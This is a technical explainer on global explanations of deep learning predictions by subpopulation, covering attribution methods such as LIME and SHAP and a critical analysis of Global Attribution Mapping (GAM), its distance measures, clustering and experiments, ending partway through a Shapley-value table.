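# Global explanations of deep learning predictions by subpopulation

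## Why one feature ranking for all inputs can mislead

A global explanation by subpopulation sorts a machine-learning model's inputs into groups and describes the model's behaviour separately in each group. Researchers use these explanations for deep neural networks and other models too large for a person to read, such as big ensembles of decision trees. More often, a global explanation is a single ranking that gives each feature one importance score for the whole dataset. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) objected in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* that most global methods still reduced a network's decisions to one set of features, and proposed Global Attribution Mapping (GAM) to find several sets.

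A trained network is a fixed function f that takes an input x, a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ called features, and returns a prediction. The features might be a patient's age and blood pressure, and the prediction the probability of heart disease. For a photograph, the features are pixel values. The network computes weighted sums of the features and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It repeats this over several layers, each using the previous layer's outputs.

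Those bends make explanation hard. In a linear model such as f = 2x₁ + x₂, raising x₁ by 1 adds 2 to the prediction for any input, so the weights explain every prediction equally well. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the contrast with iris flowers. Its linear classifier separates the species by sepal width for every flower, while its nonlinear one uses a mix of sepal width and sepal length that changes from flower to flower.

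### Scoring the features of one prediction

A local explanation describes why the model made one particular prediction. It is usually an attribution, a list of scores for how much each feature contributed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution relative to a baseline, a neutral input such as an all-black image, because measuring a feature's contribution means considering what the model would have predicted without it. Five methods recur in work on subpopulations.

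*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input by deleting words or greying out patches of an image. It runs the model on each copy and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's weights are the attribution. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

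Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, scores each feature using the slope of the prediction with respect to that feature. The slope at the input alone can miss a feature's effect entirely. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so at x = 2 the slope is zero even though x produced the entire output. The method therefore averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies this average by the change in the feature's value. The scores add up to the difference between the predictions at the input and at the baseline.

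DeepLIFT, described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), deals with flat stretches differently. It runs the network on the input and on a reference input, and records how far each neuron's activation differs between the two. A single backward pass then divides the difference in output among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the features. The scores again add up to the total difference in output.

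Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards, but it distributes the prediction itself. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) sets out the rule. In a basic version, each neuron splits its relevance among the neurons feeding it, in proportion to what each supplied, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. For images, the result is a heatmap over the pixels.

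SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, reveal the features of an input one at a time and credit each with the change it causes in the expected prediction. The order matters when the model is nonlinear, so they average over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

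The sum runs over every set S of features without feature i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. Values for the unknown features come from a reference distribution, often the training data. The number of terms grows exponentially with n, so in practice software approximates the sum.

The five methods can disagree about the same prediction. Their scores describe which features the model's output depends on, so a high score for a symptom is not evidence that the symptom causes the disease.

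### How a ranking comes out of an average

The simplest way to turn local scores into a global ranking is to average them. *Structural Magnetic Resonance Imaging Brain Age Investigation in Athletes*, a study of people with lasting symptoms after concussion, follows common practice and measures each brain feature's global importance by averaging its absolute SHAP values over all individuals. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses two kinds of average to decide which parts of the data to keep. One averages the signed scores and then takes the absolute value, which plays down any feature that pushes some predictions up and others down. The other takes absolute values before averaging, which picks out the most active features regardless of direction. For SHAP, the signed version can be useless. In a linear model with independent features, the score of feature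 i is its weight times (xᵢ − the mean of xᵢ), which averages to zero over the population however large the weight.

Permutation importance measures how much worse the model performs when one feature becomes uninformative, without using local scores. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define "model reliance" as the expected loss after swapping the feature's values between randomly paired inputs, divided by the ordinary expected loss. A value of 1 means the model does equally well without the feature's information, and a value of 2 means its loss doubles. SAGE, described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), applies the Shapley formula to the model's loss over the population, so it also gives one number per feature.

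A partial dependence curve keeps more detail. To draw it, an analyst sets one feature to a chosen value in every row of the data, leaves the other features as observed, averages the predictions, and repeats this for a range of values. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed skipping the averaging and drawing one line per input. These lines are individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, and the partial dependence curve is their average.

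The average hides differences between inputs to the extent that features interact, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Without interaction, f is the sum of a part that uses only x₁ and a part that uses only the other features. All ICE curves for x₁ then have the same shape and differ only in height, so their average shows the shape of each one. Even then, a single importance score doesn't show how a feature's effect changes with its own value. In f = x₁² + x₂, the prediction barely responds to x₁ near x₁ = 0, but near x₁ = 1 it responds twice as strongly to x₁ as to x₂, so no fixed ranking of the two features is right at both points.

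### A model whose average effect is zero

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy model whose interacting part is f = 3x₁x₂. The feature x₁ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and x₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of x₁.

If we fix x₁ and average over x₂, half the predictions equal 3x₁ and half equal −3x₁, so the average is zero for every value of x₁ and the partial dependence curve is a flat line. This flat line doesn't match the ICE curve of any input, which has slope +3 when x₂ = +1 and slope −3 when x₂ = −1.

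The Shapley values average each feature's credit over the two orders in which x₁ and x₂ can be revealed. Before either is revealed, the expected prediction is 0. Revealing x₁ first leaves it at 0, because x₂ could still be positive or negative. Revealing x₂ then moves it to 3x₁x₂, so x₂ receives all the credit. In the other order x₁ receives all the credit, so the average for each feature is 1.5x₁x₂. The table compares these results with Fisher and colleagues' model reliance, computed with squared error on labels equal to f plus random noise of variance 1. In the last two columns, the reference values come only from inputs in the same half.

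| Summary | All inputs | x₂ = +1 | x₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence on x₁ | 0 | 3x₁ | −3x₁ |
| Mean absolute Shapley value of x₁ | 1.20 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value of x₂ | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Model reliance on x₁ | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Model reliance on x₂ | 19 | 1 | 1 |

Both importance measures show that x₁ matters, which the partial dependence curve does not. But they rank x₁ and x₂ equally and don't show that raising x₁ increases half the predictions and decreases the other half. Once the inputs are split into two groups, a straight line describes each group exactly. The score of x₂ drops to zero because x₂ no longer varies within a group; it now affects predictions only through the rule that separates the groups. Anyone who reads only the rankings within the groups will therefore conclude that x₂ is irrelevant.

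### Cancellation in fitted models

Models trained on real data show the same pattern in a milder form. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a random forest to house prices in Boston census tracts and found a largely flat partial dependence curve for the average age of the homes, but the ICE curves diverged. Predicted price tended to rise with age in tracts where homes had more rooms than the median, and to fall in the others. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, describe a bicycle-rental model in which the hour of the day has a different effect on working days than on other days. Averaging over all days hides this difference, a problem they call aggregation bias. It also occurs with images. The network of Lapuschkin and colleagues relied on the wheelhouse for some ships and on the sails or the bow for others, but the average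 of the heatmaps highlights only the centre of the picture.

The evidence on how much a global ranking loses in practice is less settled than these examples suggest. *FLEX* (2025) counts how often each feature has to change to alter a model's prediction of road-accident severity. The counts for experienced and inexperienced drivers correlated with the global counts at only 0.35 and 0.50, although road surface type had a low impact everywhere. Noise in the smaller samples could partly explain these weak correlations. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to score internal features of a network on 100 sentences, then removed the features to test whether the scores had predicted the effect. Scores for the individual sentence predicted both the size and the direction of the effect better than global scores did. When the comparison covered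 only features active in the sentence, they were better only at predicting direction. This fits the toy model, where averaging still shows that x₁ matters but loses the sign of its effect.

ICE curves show such differences but do not organise them. Hundreds of overlapping lines are unreadable, and they do not identify the feature responsible for the divergence. When features are correlated, both ICE and partial dependence curves also evaluate the model at combinations of feature values that rarely occur, a weakness that *RHALE* (2023) addresses with a different kind of effect curve. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), which shows crossing ICE curves for patients in a heart-risk model, cautions that the divergence may come from noise or overfitting. The curves do establish that the fitted model treats the patients differently, but other evidence is needed to determine whether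 the patients differ medically.

### What each kind of explanation entitles a reader to claim

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation as a simple model that approximates f well over a stated set of inputs. The set is a small ball around one input for a local explanation, and all inputs on which people intend to use f for a global one. The definitions differ only in the size of the set, so an explanation can also cover a set of any size in between.

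A local explanation supports a claim about one case, such as "this applicant's low income reduced this score, compared with the baseline", but not about the next applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. Even for a single case, a local score can partly reflect how the model treats quite different inputs. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) considers a model that uses only x₁ and x₂ when x₆ is negative and only x₃ and x₄ when x₆ is positive. For an input with negative x₆, SHAP can still give x₃ and x₄ nonzero scores, because the calculation averages over cases in which x₆ is unknown and the other formula might apply.

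A global ranking supports claims about totals and averages, such as "scrambling income across this population doubles the model's loss". It does not establish that income mattered for any given person. It also applies to only one model, and Fisher and colleagues stress that another model with almost the same accuracy may rely on different features.

A subpopulation explanation supports a claim about the members of a group, such as "for inputs with x₂ = +1, each extra unit of x₁ raises the prediction by 3". The claim applies to individual members only if the model treats them alike. Amoukou and Brunel therefore require that the importance of every feature vary little between inputs in a group, so that the group's average can stand for each member. Grouping inputs by a familiar label does not guarantee this. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025)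 uses the term "semi-local" for explanations of what the images of one class share. Yet the class of ships alone contained at least three different patterns of reliance.

### Clusters and regions

There are two main ways to find the groups. The first is to compute a representation of every input, such as its attribution or its ICE curve, cluster similar ones, and then look for what the members of each cluster have in common. Herbinger and colleagues cite a method by Britton that clusters ICE curves by their slopes and then fits a decision tree to describe the clusters. The second is to split the inputs by rules from the start. An algorithm tries simple questions about the features, such as "is x₂ positive?", keeps the one that leaves the model's behaviour most uniform within each resulting group, and repeats the search within each group.

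The first procedure yields clusters, which are sets of inputs with similar representations, while the second yields regions, which are parts of the input space with a stated boundary. You can place a new input in a region by checking its feature values, but to place it in a cluster you have to compute its representation and find the nearest group. Two members of one cluster may also have little in common as inputs. Amoukou and Brunel combine the two approaches. They cluster inputs by how much the loss grows when each feature is unavailable, then assign any new input to the cluster whose members are nearest to it in the original features. Each cluster then has a region, but the region is defined by distances and is harder to describe in words than a threshold on x₂.

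Whether a method can separate inputs that a model treats differently depends on how it represents them. In the toy model, the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same Shapley values, 1.5 for each feature, but the prediction rises with x₁ at the first and falls at the second. Clustering the Shapley values therefore cannot separate these inputs, but clustering the slopes of their ICE curves for x₁ can, and so can a split on x₂. Rules such as that split are also limited, because a short list of thresholds cannot describe every group that a network treats differently, especially when the features are raw pixels. Herbinger and colleagues still prefer rules, citing earlier work in which clustering the curves first led to misleading interpretations.

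Researchers often use "regional", "subgroup" and "cohort explanations" to mean the same thing, so readers cannot tell from the name alone whether a method forms its groups by clustering or by rules.

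## Grouping inputs whose attributions are similar

A person checking a model may have time to read ten local explanations, but not ten thousand. SP-LIME picks a handful of explanations that together cover as many important features as possible. Global Attribution Mapping (GAM) sorts every explanation into a group, then shows one explanation from each group along with the group's size.

### Picking a few explanations with SP-LIME

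Ribeiro and colleagues introduced SP-LIME (for "submodular pick") alongside LIME itself. It runs LIME on every input and writes the absolute scores into a table W, with one row per input and one column per feature. Each feature j then gets a global importance, which is higher if the feature helps to explain many inputs:

Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ )

The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. SP-LIME looks for the set V of B rows with the highest coverage, which is the total importance of all features with a nonzero score in at least one chosen row:

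c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ × [1 if Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V, otherwise 0]

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so there is no known fast algorithm that works for every table. SP-LIME instead adds one row at a time, always choosing the row that raises coverage most. The coverage a row adds never increases as the chosen set grows, which guarantees that this greedy procedure reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. In a toy example with five documents and five words, the procedure picks the second document, skips the third because the second already contains its words, and then picks the fifth, which contains only new words. The two chosen documents cover every word but one.

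The choice of explanations affected how well people could compare and improve classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers two classifiers that separate texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One relied on accidental clues, such as words in the message headers. It did better than the other on the original test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on newly collected web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Workers who read explanations of six documents identified the classifier that did better on the web pages more often when SP-LIME had picked the documents than when they were picked at random. In a second task, other workers marked words that the classifier relying on accidental clues should ignore. Retraining without those words improved it, and SP-LIME's picks again led to better classifiers than random ones.

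SP-LIME doesn't connect the chosen explanations to the rest of the data. Ibrahim and colleagues object that the reader cannot tell whether an explanation represents half the dataset or a single odd input. Another weakness is that the coverage formula checks only whether a score is above zero. Suppose a model relies 93% on feature A for half the inputs and 95% on feature B for the others. Any one explanation has nonzero scores for both features, so it achieves full coverage. Adding an explanation from the other half doesn't increase coverage, so SP-LIME will include one only by chance.

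### From attributions to distances

GAM accepts attributions from any local method. It first divides the absolute value of each score by the sum of the absolute values, so that scores of −6, 3 and 1 become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This puts all attributions on the same scale but discards the direction of each feature's effect.

The next step measures how far apart two attributions are. Ibrahim and colleagues treat an attribution as a ranking of the features in which each feature also carries a weight, and they offer two distances from the statistics of rankings. Let a and b be two normalised attributions, let rₐ(i) and r_b(i) be the ranks of feature i in each, and let wᵢ = aᵢ × bᵢ. The weighted Kendall distance is

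K(a, b) = Σ wᵢwⱼ, summed over all pairs of features i and j that a and b rank in opposite orders.

The weighted Spearman distance is

S(a, b) = Σ wᵢ (rₐ(i) − r_b(i))², summed over all features.

The weights make disagreements about important features count for more. For example, swapping the last two scores of the attribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.06, 0.04) produces a Kendall distance of about 0.000006 from the original, while swapping the first two produces a distance of 0.032, more than 5,000 times as large. An unweighted count would treat the two swaps as equal.

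Kendall's distance compares every pair of features, so its computing time grows with the square of the number of features. Spearman's distance requires little more than sorting them. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend Spearman's for large problems. They also favor it because it makes differences between attributions more pronounced.

### Clustering with K-medoids

GAM then groups the attributions with K-medoids clustering. A medoid is the member of a cluster with the smallest total distance to the other members, so it is always the attribution of an actual input. K-means instead uses the average of each cluster as its centre, but an average makes little sense for distances between rankings.

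The user chooses the number of clusters K, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Pick K attributions at random as the initial medoids.
2. Assign every attribution to its nearest medoid.
3. In each cluster, make the member with the smallest total distance to the others the new medoid.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes or a set number of rounds has passed.

Schubert and Rousseeuw (2020) show in *Fast and Eager k-Medoids Clustering* that this simple alternating scheme easily gets stuck in suboptimal solutions. With six points on a line at 0, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, K = 2, and initial medoids at 10 and 13, the points 0, 10 and 11 join the first medoid and the other three join the second. Each medoid is already the best in its cluster, so the algorithm stops with a total distance of 13. Medoids at 0 and 12 would give a total of 6. PAM (Partitioning Around Medoids) finds this solution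 because it tries swapping each medoid with every other point and reassigns the points in each trial.

This failure is a problem for a method meant to find subpopulations. The point at 0 is like a small group of inputs that the model treats unusually, and the alternating scheme has merged it into a larger cluster. Running GAM from several random starts or replacing the alternating scheme with PAM lowers the risk.

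### Choosing the number of clusters

As a starting point for K, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the silhouette score. For each attribution i, let aᵢ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and let bᵢ be its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

sᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ) / max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

A silhouette near 1 means the attribution is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, 0 means it lies on the border between two clusters, and a negative value means it is closer to another cluster. The user runs the clustering for several values of K and keeps the one with the highest average silhouette.

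Lenssen and Schubert (2023), in *Medoid Silhouette clustering with automatic cluster number selection*, warn that the silhouette score can favour poor solutions when clusters differ greatly in size or have irregular shapes. The score also needs at least two clusters, because bᵢ depends on another cluster. Someone who relies on it will therefore always find subpopulations, even if the model treats all inputs alike.

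### What GAM reports and what it costs

For each cluster, GAM reports the medoid's scores and the number of inputs. It also records which cluster each input belongs to, which SP-LIME does not. In *Global Attribution Mapping (GAM) and neural networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and Modarres give the example of a model that diagnoses flu. GAM might show that the model relies on headache and fatigue for one group of patients and on fever and sneezing for another, and a doctor could then look up the patients in each group. The three worked at the bank Capital One, whose open-source library, *GAM (Global Attribution Mapping)*, takes a file of attributions and returns each cluster's medoid scores, size and members.

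The clustering takes much more computation as the number of inputs n grows. GAM computes a distance for every pair of inputs, about 2 million for 2,000 inputs and 5 billion for 100,000. Ibrahim and colleagues state that each round of clustering into K clusters then takes time proportional to n(n − K)². That looks too high, since Schubert and Rousseeuw state that each round of the alternating scheme takes time proportional to n² once the distances are available. For 2,000 inputs and two clusters, the two formulas give about 8 billion and 4 million steps.

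For large datasets, analysts usually cluster a random sample and assign each remaining input to the nearest medoid. Sampling also reduces the time spent computing attributions, which can take longer than the clustering. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed up to three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest, and about ten minutes for one prediction of a large image network. At ten minutes each, attributions for 1,000 images would take about a week.

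### Opposite explanations can count as close

GAM's distances have a flaw that shows up with just two features. Suppose the model relies almost entirely on feature A for one input and on feature B for another, so that the attributions are (0.93, 0.07) and (0.05, 0.95). The two rank the features in opposite orders, so the Kendall distance has a single term:

- w₁ = 0.93 × 0.05 = 0.0465
- w₂ = 0.07 × 0.95 = 0.0665
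- K = 0.0465 × 0.0665 ≈ 0.003

Suppose instead that the model uses both features about equally for two inputs, with attributions (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51). Both weights are 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.2499. The distance between these nearly identical explanations is about 0.062, which is 20 times the distance between the two opposite ones.

The cause is the multiplication in wᵢ = aᵢ × bᵢ. A feature that is important in one attribution and negligible in the other gets a small weight, although a user would most want to find this disagreement. Spearman's distance uses the same weights and has the same problem. The table adds the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the scores.

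| Pair of attributions | Manhattan | Kendall | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.93, 0.07) and (0.05, 0.95) | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0.113 |
| (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) | 0.04 | 0.062 | 0.500 |
| (0.93, 0.07) and (0.49, 0.51) | 0.88 | 0.016 | 0.491 |
| (0.93, 0.07) and (0.51, 0.49) | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

Neither distance is a metric, although Ibrahim and colleagues describe both as metrics. A metric must satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point can't be shorter than the direct route. The direct Kendall distance from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) is 0.062, but the route through (0.93, 0.07) has length 0 + 0.016. For the same three points, Spearman's distance is 0.500 by the direct route and 0.491 by the detour. A metric must also give different points a positive distance, and the last two rows of the table violate this requirement.

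If the weights were the same for every pair of attributions, Kendall's distance would satisfy the triangle inequality. When two attributions order a pair of features differently, any third attribution must order that pair differently from one of them, so the sum of its distances to the two includes the same penalty at least once. GAM recalculates the weights for each pair of attributions, so this argument does not apply.

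The algorithm still runs despite this, because k-medoids needs only a number for each pair of attributions. Schubert and Rousseeuw note that neither the definition of a medoid nor PAM assumes the triangle inequality. GAM still places every attribution with its nearest medoid, but the two may not be similar. An input with scores (0.51, 0.49) is at distance zero from a medoid with scores (0.93, 0.07), so the report can describe the input as relying almost entirely on A. The problem is worse for explanations with many exact zeros. LIME usually limits an explanation of a text to a few words, and two explanations that share no words are at distance zero, so they can end up in the same cluster.

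The silhouette score won't reveal the problem, because it uses the same distances. A simple check is to compute the Manhattan distance from each medoid to the members of its cluster. If many members are far away, the medoid's bar chart doesn't describe them.

### Results on synthetic data

Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on data for which they knew the right answer. Each input has two features, A and B, and belongs to class 1 or class 2. The inputs come in two groups:

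- In the first group, A lies between 0 and 1 for class 1 and between 1 and 2 for class 2, while B is random between 0 and 2. Only A predicts the class.
- In the second group, B lies between 3 and 4 for class 1 and between 4 and 5 for class 2, while A is random between 3 and 5. Only B predicts the class.

A small network with four hidden neurons learned the task with 99% accuracy. GAM was run on LIME attributions for 2,000 test inputs with several values of K, and K = 2 gave the best silhouette score. The experiment was then repeated with 75% of the inputs in the first group.

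| Version | Medoid's scores (A, B) | Inputs in cluster | Inputs expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 0.93, 0.07 | 953 | 1,000 |
| | 0.05, 0.95 | 1,047 | 1,000 |
| 75/25 groups | 0.94, 0.06 | 1,436 | 1,500 |
| | 0.13, 0.87 | 564 | 500 |

The cluster sizes are close to the design, and each medoid gives most of its weight to the right feature. The opposite medoids are the pair in the worked example, and GAM separated them even though they are only 0.003 apart. With two features, only two rankings are possible, and both formulas give a distance of zero between attributions with the same ranking, so any positive distance between the two rankings is enough to separate them.

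This also makes the test easier to pass than it appears. Two clusters, one for each ranking, get a perfect silhouette score whenever both rankings occur and no attribution score is exactly zero, so K = 2 would have scored best for almost any model with two features. Every member of a cluster is also an equally good medoid, because the distance between any two members is zero. The score of 0.93 therefore comes from an arbitrary member, and another run could have reported a less lopsided one.

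The experiment mainly shows that LIME ranked the correct feature first for roughly the right share of inputs. Even that evidence is incomplete, because the published figures compare only cluster sizes, so errors in opposite directions would cancel out. The result also depends on the attribution method, since the clusters changed a good deal with methods that need a baseline input.

The two groups are also far apart in the original data. Both features lie between 0 and 2 for every input in the first group, and between 3 and 5 for every input in the second. Clustering the raw inputs would recover the groups perfectly, as would the rule "A is below 2.5". A harder test would mix the groups in input space, so that only the model's behaviour distinguished them.

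### Mushrooms and irises

To test GAM on real data, Ibrahim and colleagues trained a network to recognise poisonous mushrooms from 23 categorical features such as odour, habitat and cap shape. The network reached about 99% accuracy. They then ran GAM with Spearman's distance on attributions for 1,000 mushrooms, once each for DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LIME. Each run produced three clusters.

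They then trained XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, on the same task. On average, 7 of the 10 most important features in GAM's explanations were also in XGBoost's top 10, compared with about 4 if both sets were picked at random from the 23 features. But the authors acknowledge that XGBoost is a different model and may rely on different features. Its importance scores also form a single ranking for the whole dataset, so they can't confirm that the three clusters are real.

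The clusters differ only slightly. With DeepLIFT attributions, an average of 8 of the top 10 features were the same in all three. The paper's preprint and conference versions differ on which feature matters most. In the preprint, spore-print colour is the most important feature for 54% of the mushrooms and odour for the others. In the conference version, Ibrahim and colleagues report that odour ranks first in every cluster and that the top features have similar weights throughout. The baseline input may have changed between versions. If the conference version is right, a single ranking would have described these mushrooms almost as well as three.

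The results for iris flowers are clearer. A network classified the flowers into three species with 90% accuracy, using the length and width of their petals and sepals. The silhouette score for clusters of LIME attributions was 0.95 for three clusters, compared with 0.65 for two and 0.78 for four. All but one flower fell in the cluster that matched its predicted species. The table compares the medoids with the absolute weights of a logistic regression, a linear classifier fitted separately for each species.

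| Feature | Setosa: GAM | Setosa: linear | Versicolor: GAM | Versicolor: linear | Virginica: GAM | Virginica: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Sepal width | 0.61 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Petal length | 0.03 | 1.66 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 1.39 |
| Petal width | 0.35 | 1.45 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 2.32 |

The linear classifier's weights agree well with GAM's medoids for virginica and fairly well for versicolor. For setosa, the linear classifier gives petal length the largest weight, while GAM's medoid gives it almost none. Petal length and petal width are strongly correlated in irises, so two accurate models can easily differ in which one they use.

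The clusters may also match the species because LIME explains one class at a time. If the authors explained each flower's predicted species, as is usual, the attributions for a setosa and a virginica describe two different outputs of the network. That alone could separate them, even if the network treated all the flowers within each species alike.

### Studies with people

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran three small studies using data on applications for home-equity credit. In the first, they trained a network on seven useful features and three features of random noise. They hid the feature names, showed GAM's bar charts to 55 crowd workers, and asked them to remove the three least important features. The workers removed the noise in 94% of cases. In the second, 55 workers were asked to name the five most important features in each of two clusters. They succeeded in 97% of cases for one cluster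 and 92% for the other.

These studies show that people can read the charts and that the noise features had the shortest bars. A single ranking for the whole dataset could also have placed the noise features last, so the results don't show that dividing the inputs into groups helped.

In the third study, 55 credit-modelling practitioners compared a GAM explanation with an SP-LIME explanation, each made up of two attributions, and said which, if either, would help them improve the model more intuitively. Their answers split almost evenly between GAM, SP-LIME and no preference, though a question about intuition may not reflect the value of knowing how many inputs an explanation covers. Ribeiro and colleagues used a more informative task in their own study, asking workers to pick the classifier that worked better on new data. Nobody appears to have run such a test with GAM.

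### Later use and alternatives

GAM has seen modest use. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists the *gam* library with 34 stars, 237 downloads in a month and some continuing maintenance. A patent, *Techniques to perform global attribution mappings to provide insights in neural networks*, covers the procedure for explaining credit-risk assessments. Reviews mention the method without testing it, and not always accurately. *Enhancing interpretability and accuracy of AI models in healthcare* credits it to a 2024 paper by other researchers and confuses it with generalized additive models, which share the abbreviation.

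Other work also clusters attributions, usually without the rank distances. *SUBPLEX* (2020), a visual tool for exploring subpopulations, uses K-means, which relies on straight-line distances. It first compresses the attributions with principal component analysis, which replaces the features with a few weighted combinations that preserve most of the variation. This is meant to keep small disturbances from distorting the distances when there are many features and most scores are near zero. In a test, the clustering still recovered two known groups after 1,000 to 10,000 columns of noise were added. Ibrahim and colleagues had rejected K-means because it ignores the ranking of the features. On the two-feature examples, however, straight-line distance gives the sensible answer, placing the opposite explanations 44 times as far apart as the near-ties.

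*Mapping Heterogeneity in Psychological Risk Among University Students Using Explainable Machine Learning* applies the idea to a model that predicts students' risk of psychological problems. The researchers computed SHAP values for 130 students and fitted a Gaussian mixture, which models the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds. A student can belong partly to several groups, whereas K-medoids puts each input in exactly one. A criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters selected three groups. Unlike the silhouette score, this kind of criterion can select a single group. The sample is small for such a flexible model. Even with only the 20 most influential features, a mixture of three clouds of unrestricted shape would have 692 parameters.

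Researchers also differ in how they summarise a cluster. Amoukou and Brunel average the importance scores of its members, which uses all the data but can produce a profile that fits no actual input. They point out that any other global method would also work within a cluster, such as fitting a linear model to its members.

*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) selects a subset of local explanations, as SP-LIME does, but bases the selection on how well they predict the original model's outputs. It starts with several hundred local explanations, each a small model such as the linear one that LIME fits. It applies every small model to every input and measures how far each prediction is from the original model's. A greedy algorithm then selects a few small models that together keep the average error low and bring as many inputs as possible within a set error tolerance. The method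 then assigns each input to the selected model with the lowest error on it.

Coverage here means the share of inputs that at least one selected model predicts well, whereas SP-LIME's coverage counts features. The result therefore includes group sizes and memberships, which SP-LIME lacks, and a measure of error, which GAM lacks. In tests on twelve datasets, five small models were often about as accurate on new inputs as the full set of 500. On the Adult census dataset, the selection matched or beat SP-LIME's in both error and coverage. Seppäläinen and colleagues did not compare it with GAM.

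On the same census data, however, one linear model for all inputs had a lower average error on new inputs than even the full set of local explanations. The linear model came within the tolerance for only about 60% of inputs, so which approach looks better depends on the measure. The method also needs explanations that make predictions, so it can't use attributions that are only lists of scores, which GAM accepts. The selection ignores where the inputs lie, so the members of a group may be scattered across the input space. To place a new input, Seppäläinen and colleagues find the most similar input in the training data and use its group.

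## Choosing what to cluster: raw inputs, attributions or losses

Clustering needs a list of numbers for each input. GAM uses the input's attributions, but an analyst could instead use its raw feature values or the amounts by which the prediction error grows when each feature is missing.

Amoukou and Brunel compare these options on the example described earlier, a function that switches between two formulas:

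f = x₁ + x₂ when x₆ ≤ 0, and f = x₃ + x₄ when x₆ > 0

The six features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and x₅ has no effect. The correct groups are the two halves of the data on either side of x₆ = 0. In the first half, x₁ and x₂ are active and x₃ and x₄ are not, and in the second half this is reversed.

Clustering the raw inputs is unlikely to find these halves. The data fill a six-dimensional cube evenly, so K-means with two clusters cuts the cube in half, and a cut across x₆ reduces the spread within clusters by as much as a cut across any other feature. Amoukou and Brunel argue that raw-input clustering rediscovers the switch x₆, with the other features acting as noise, but their calculation starts from the averages of the two correct groups, which K-means would first have to find. In their experiment, a decision tree trained to predict the raw-input clusters split first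 on the useless feature x₅ instead of x₆.

### Shapley values credit the unused formula

Shapley values depend on f, but they mix the two formulas. The function is a sum of four terms, each containing x₆ and one other feature. For an input with x₆ ≤ 0, the credit for x₁ therefore depends only on whether we reveal x₁ before or after x₆.

- If x₁ comes first, the expected prediction changes by x₁/2, because there is still a 50% chance that x₆ will switch x₁ off.
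- If x₆ comes first, x₁ is certain to count, and revealing it changes the expected prediction by x₁.

The two orders are equally likely, so x₁ receives (x₁/2 + x₁)/2 = ¾x₁. Adding x₃ before x₆ changes the expected prediction by half of x₃, since f might still depend on x₃ once x₆ is known. Adding it after x₆ changes nothing, so x₃ receives ¼x₃ on average, although f does not depend on x₃ for this input. Similarly, x₂ receives ¾x₂ and x₄ receives ¼x₄. The remainder, (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/4, goes to x₆.

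The table shows this calculation for one input, whose prediction is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The last column repeats it with reference values taken only from inputs with x₆ ≤ 0.

| Feature | Value | Role | Shapley value, all references | Shapley value, references from the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | active | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | active | 0.15 | 0.20 |
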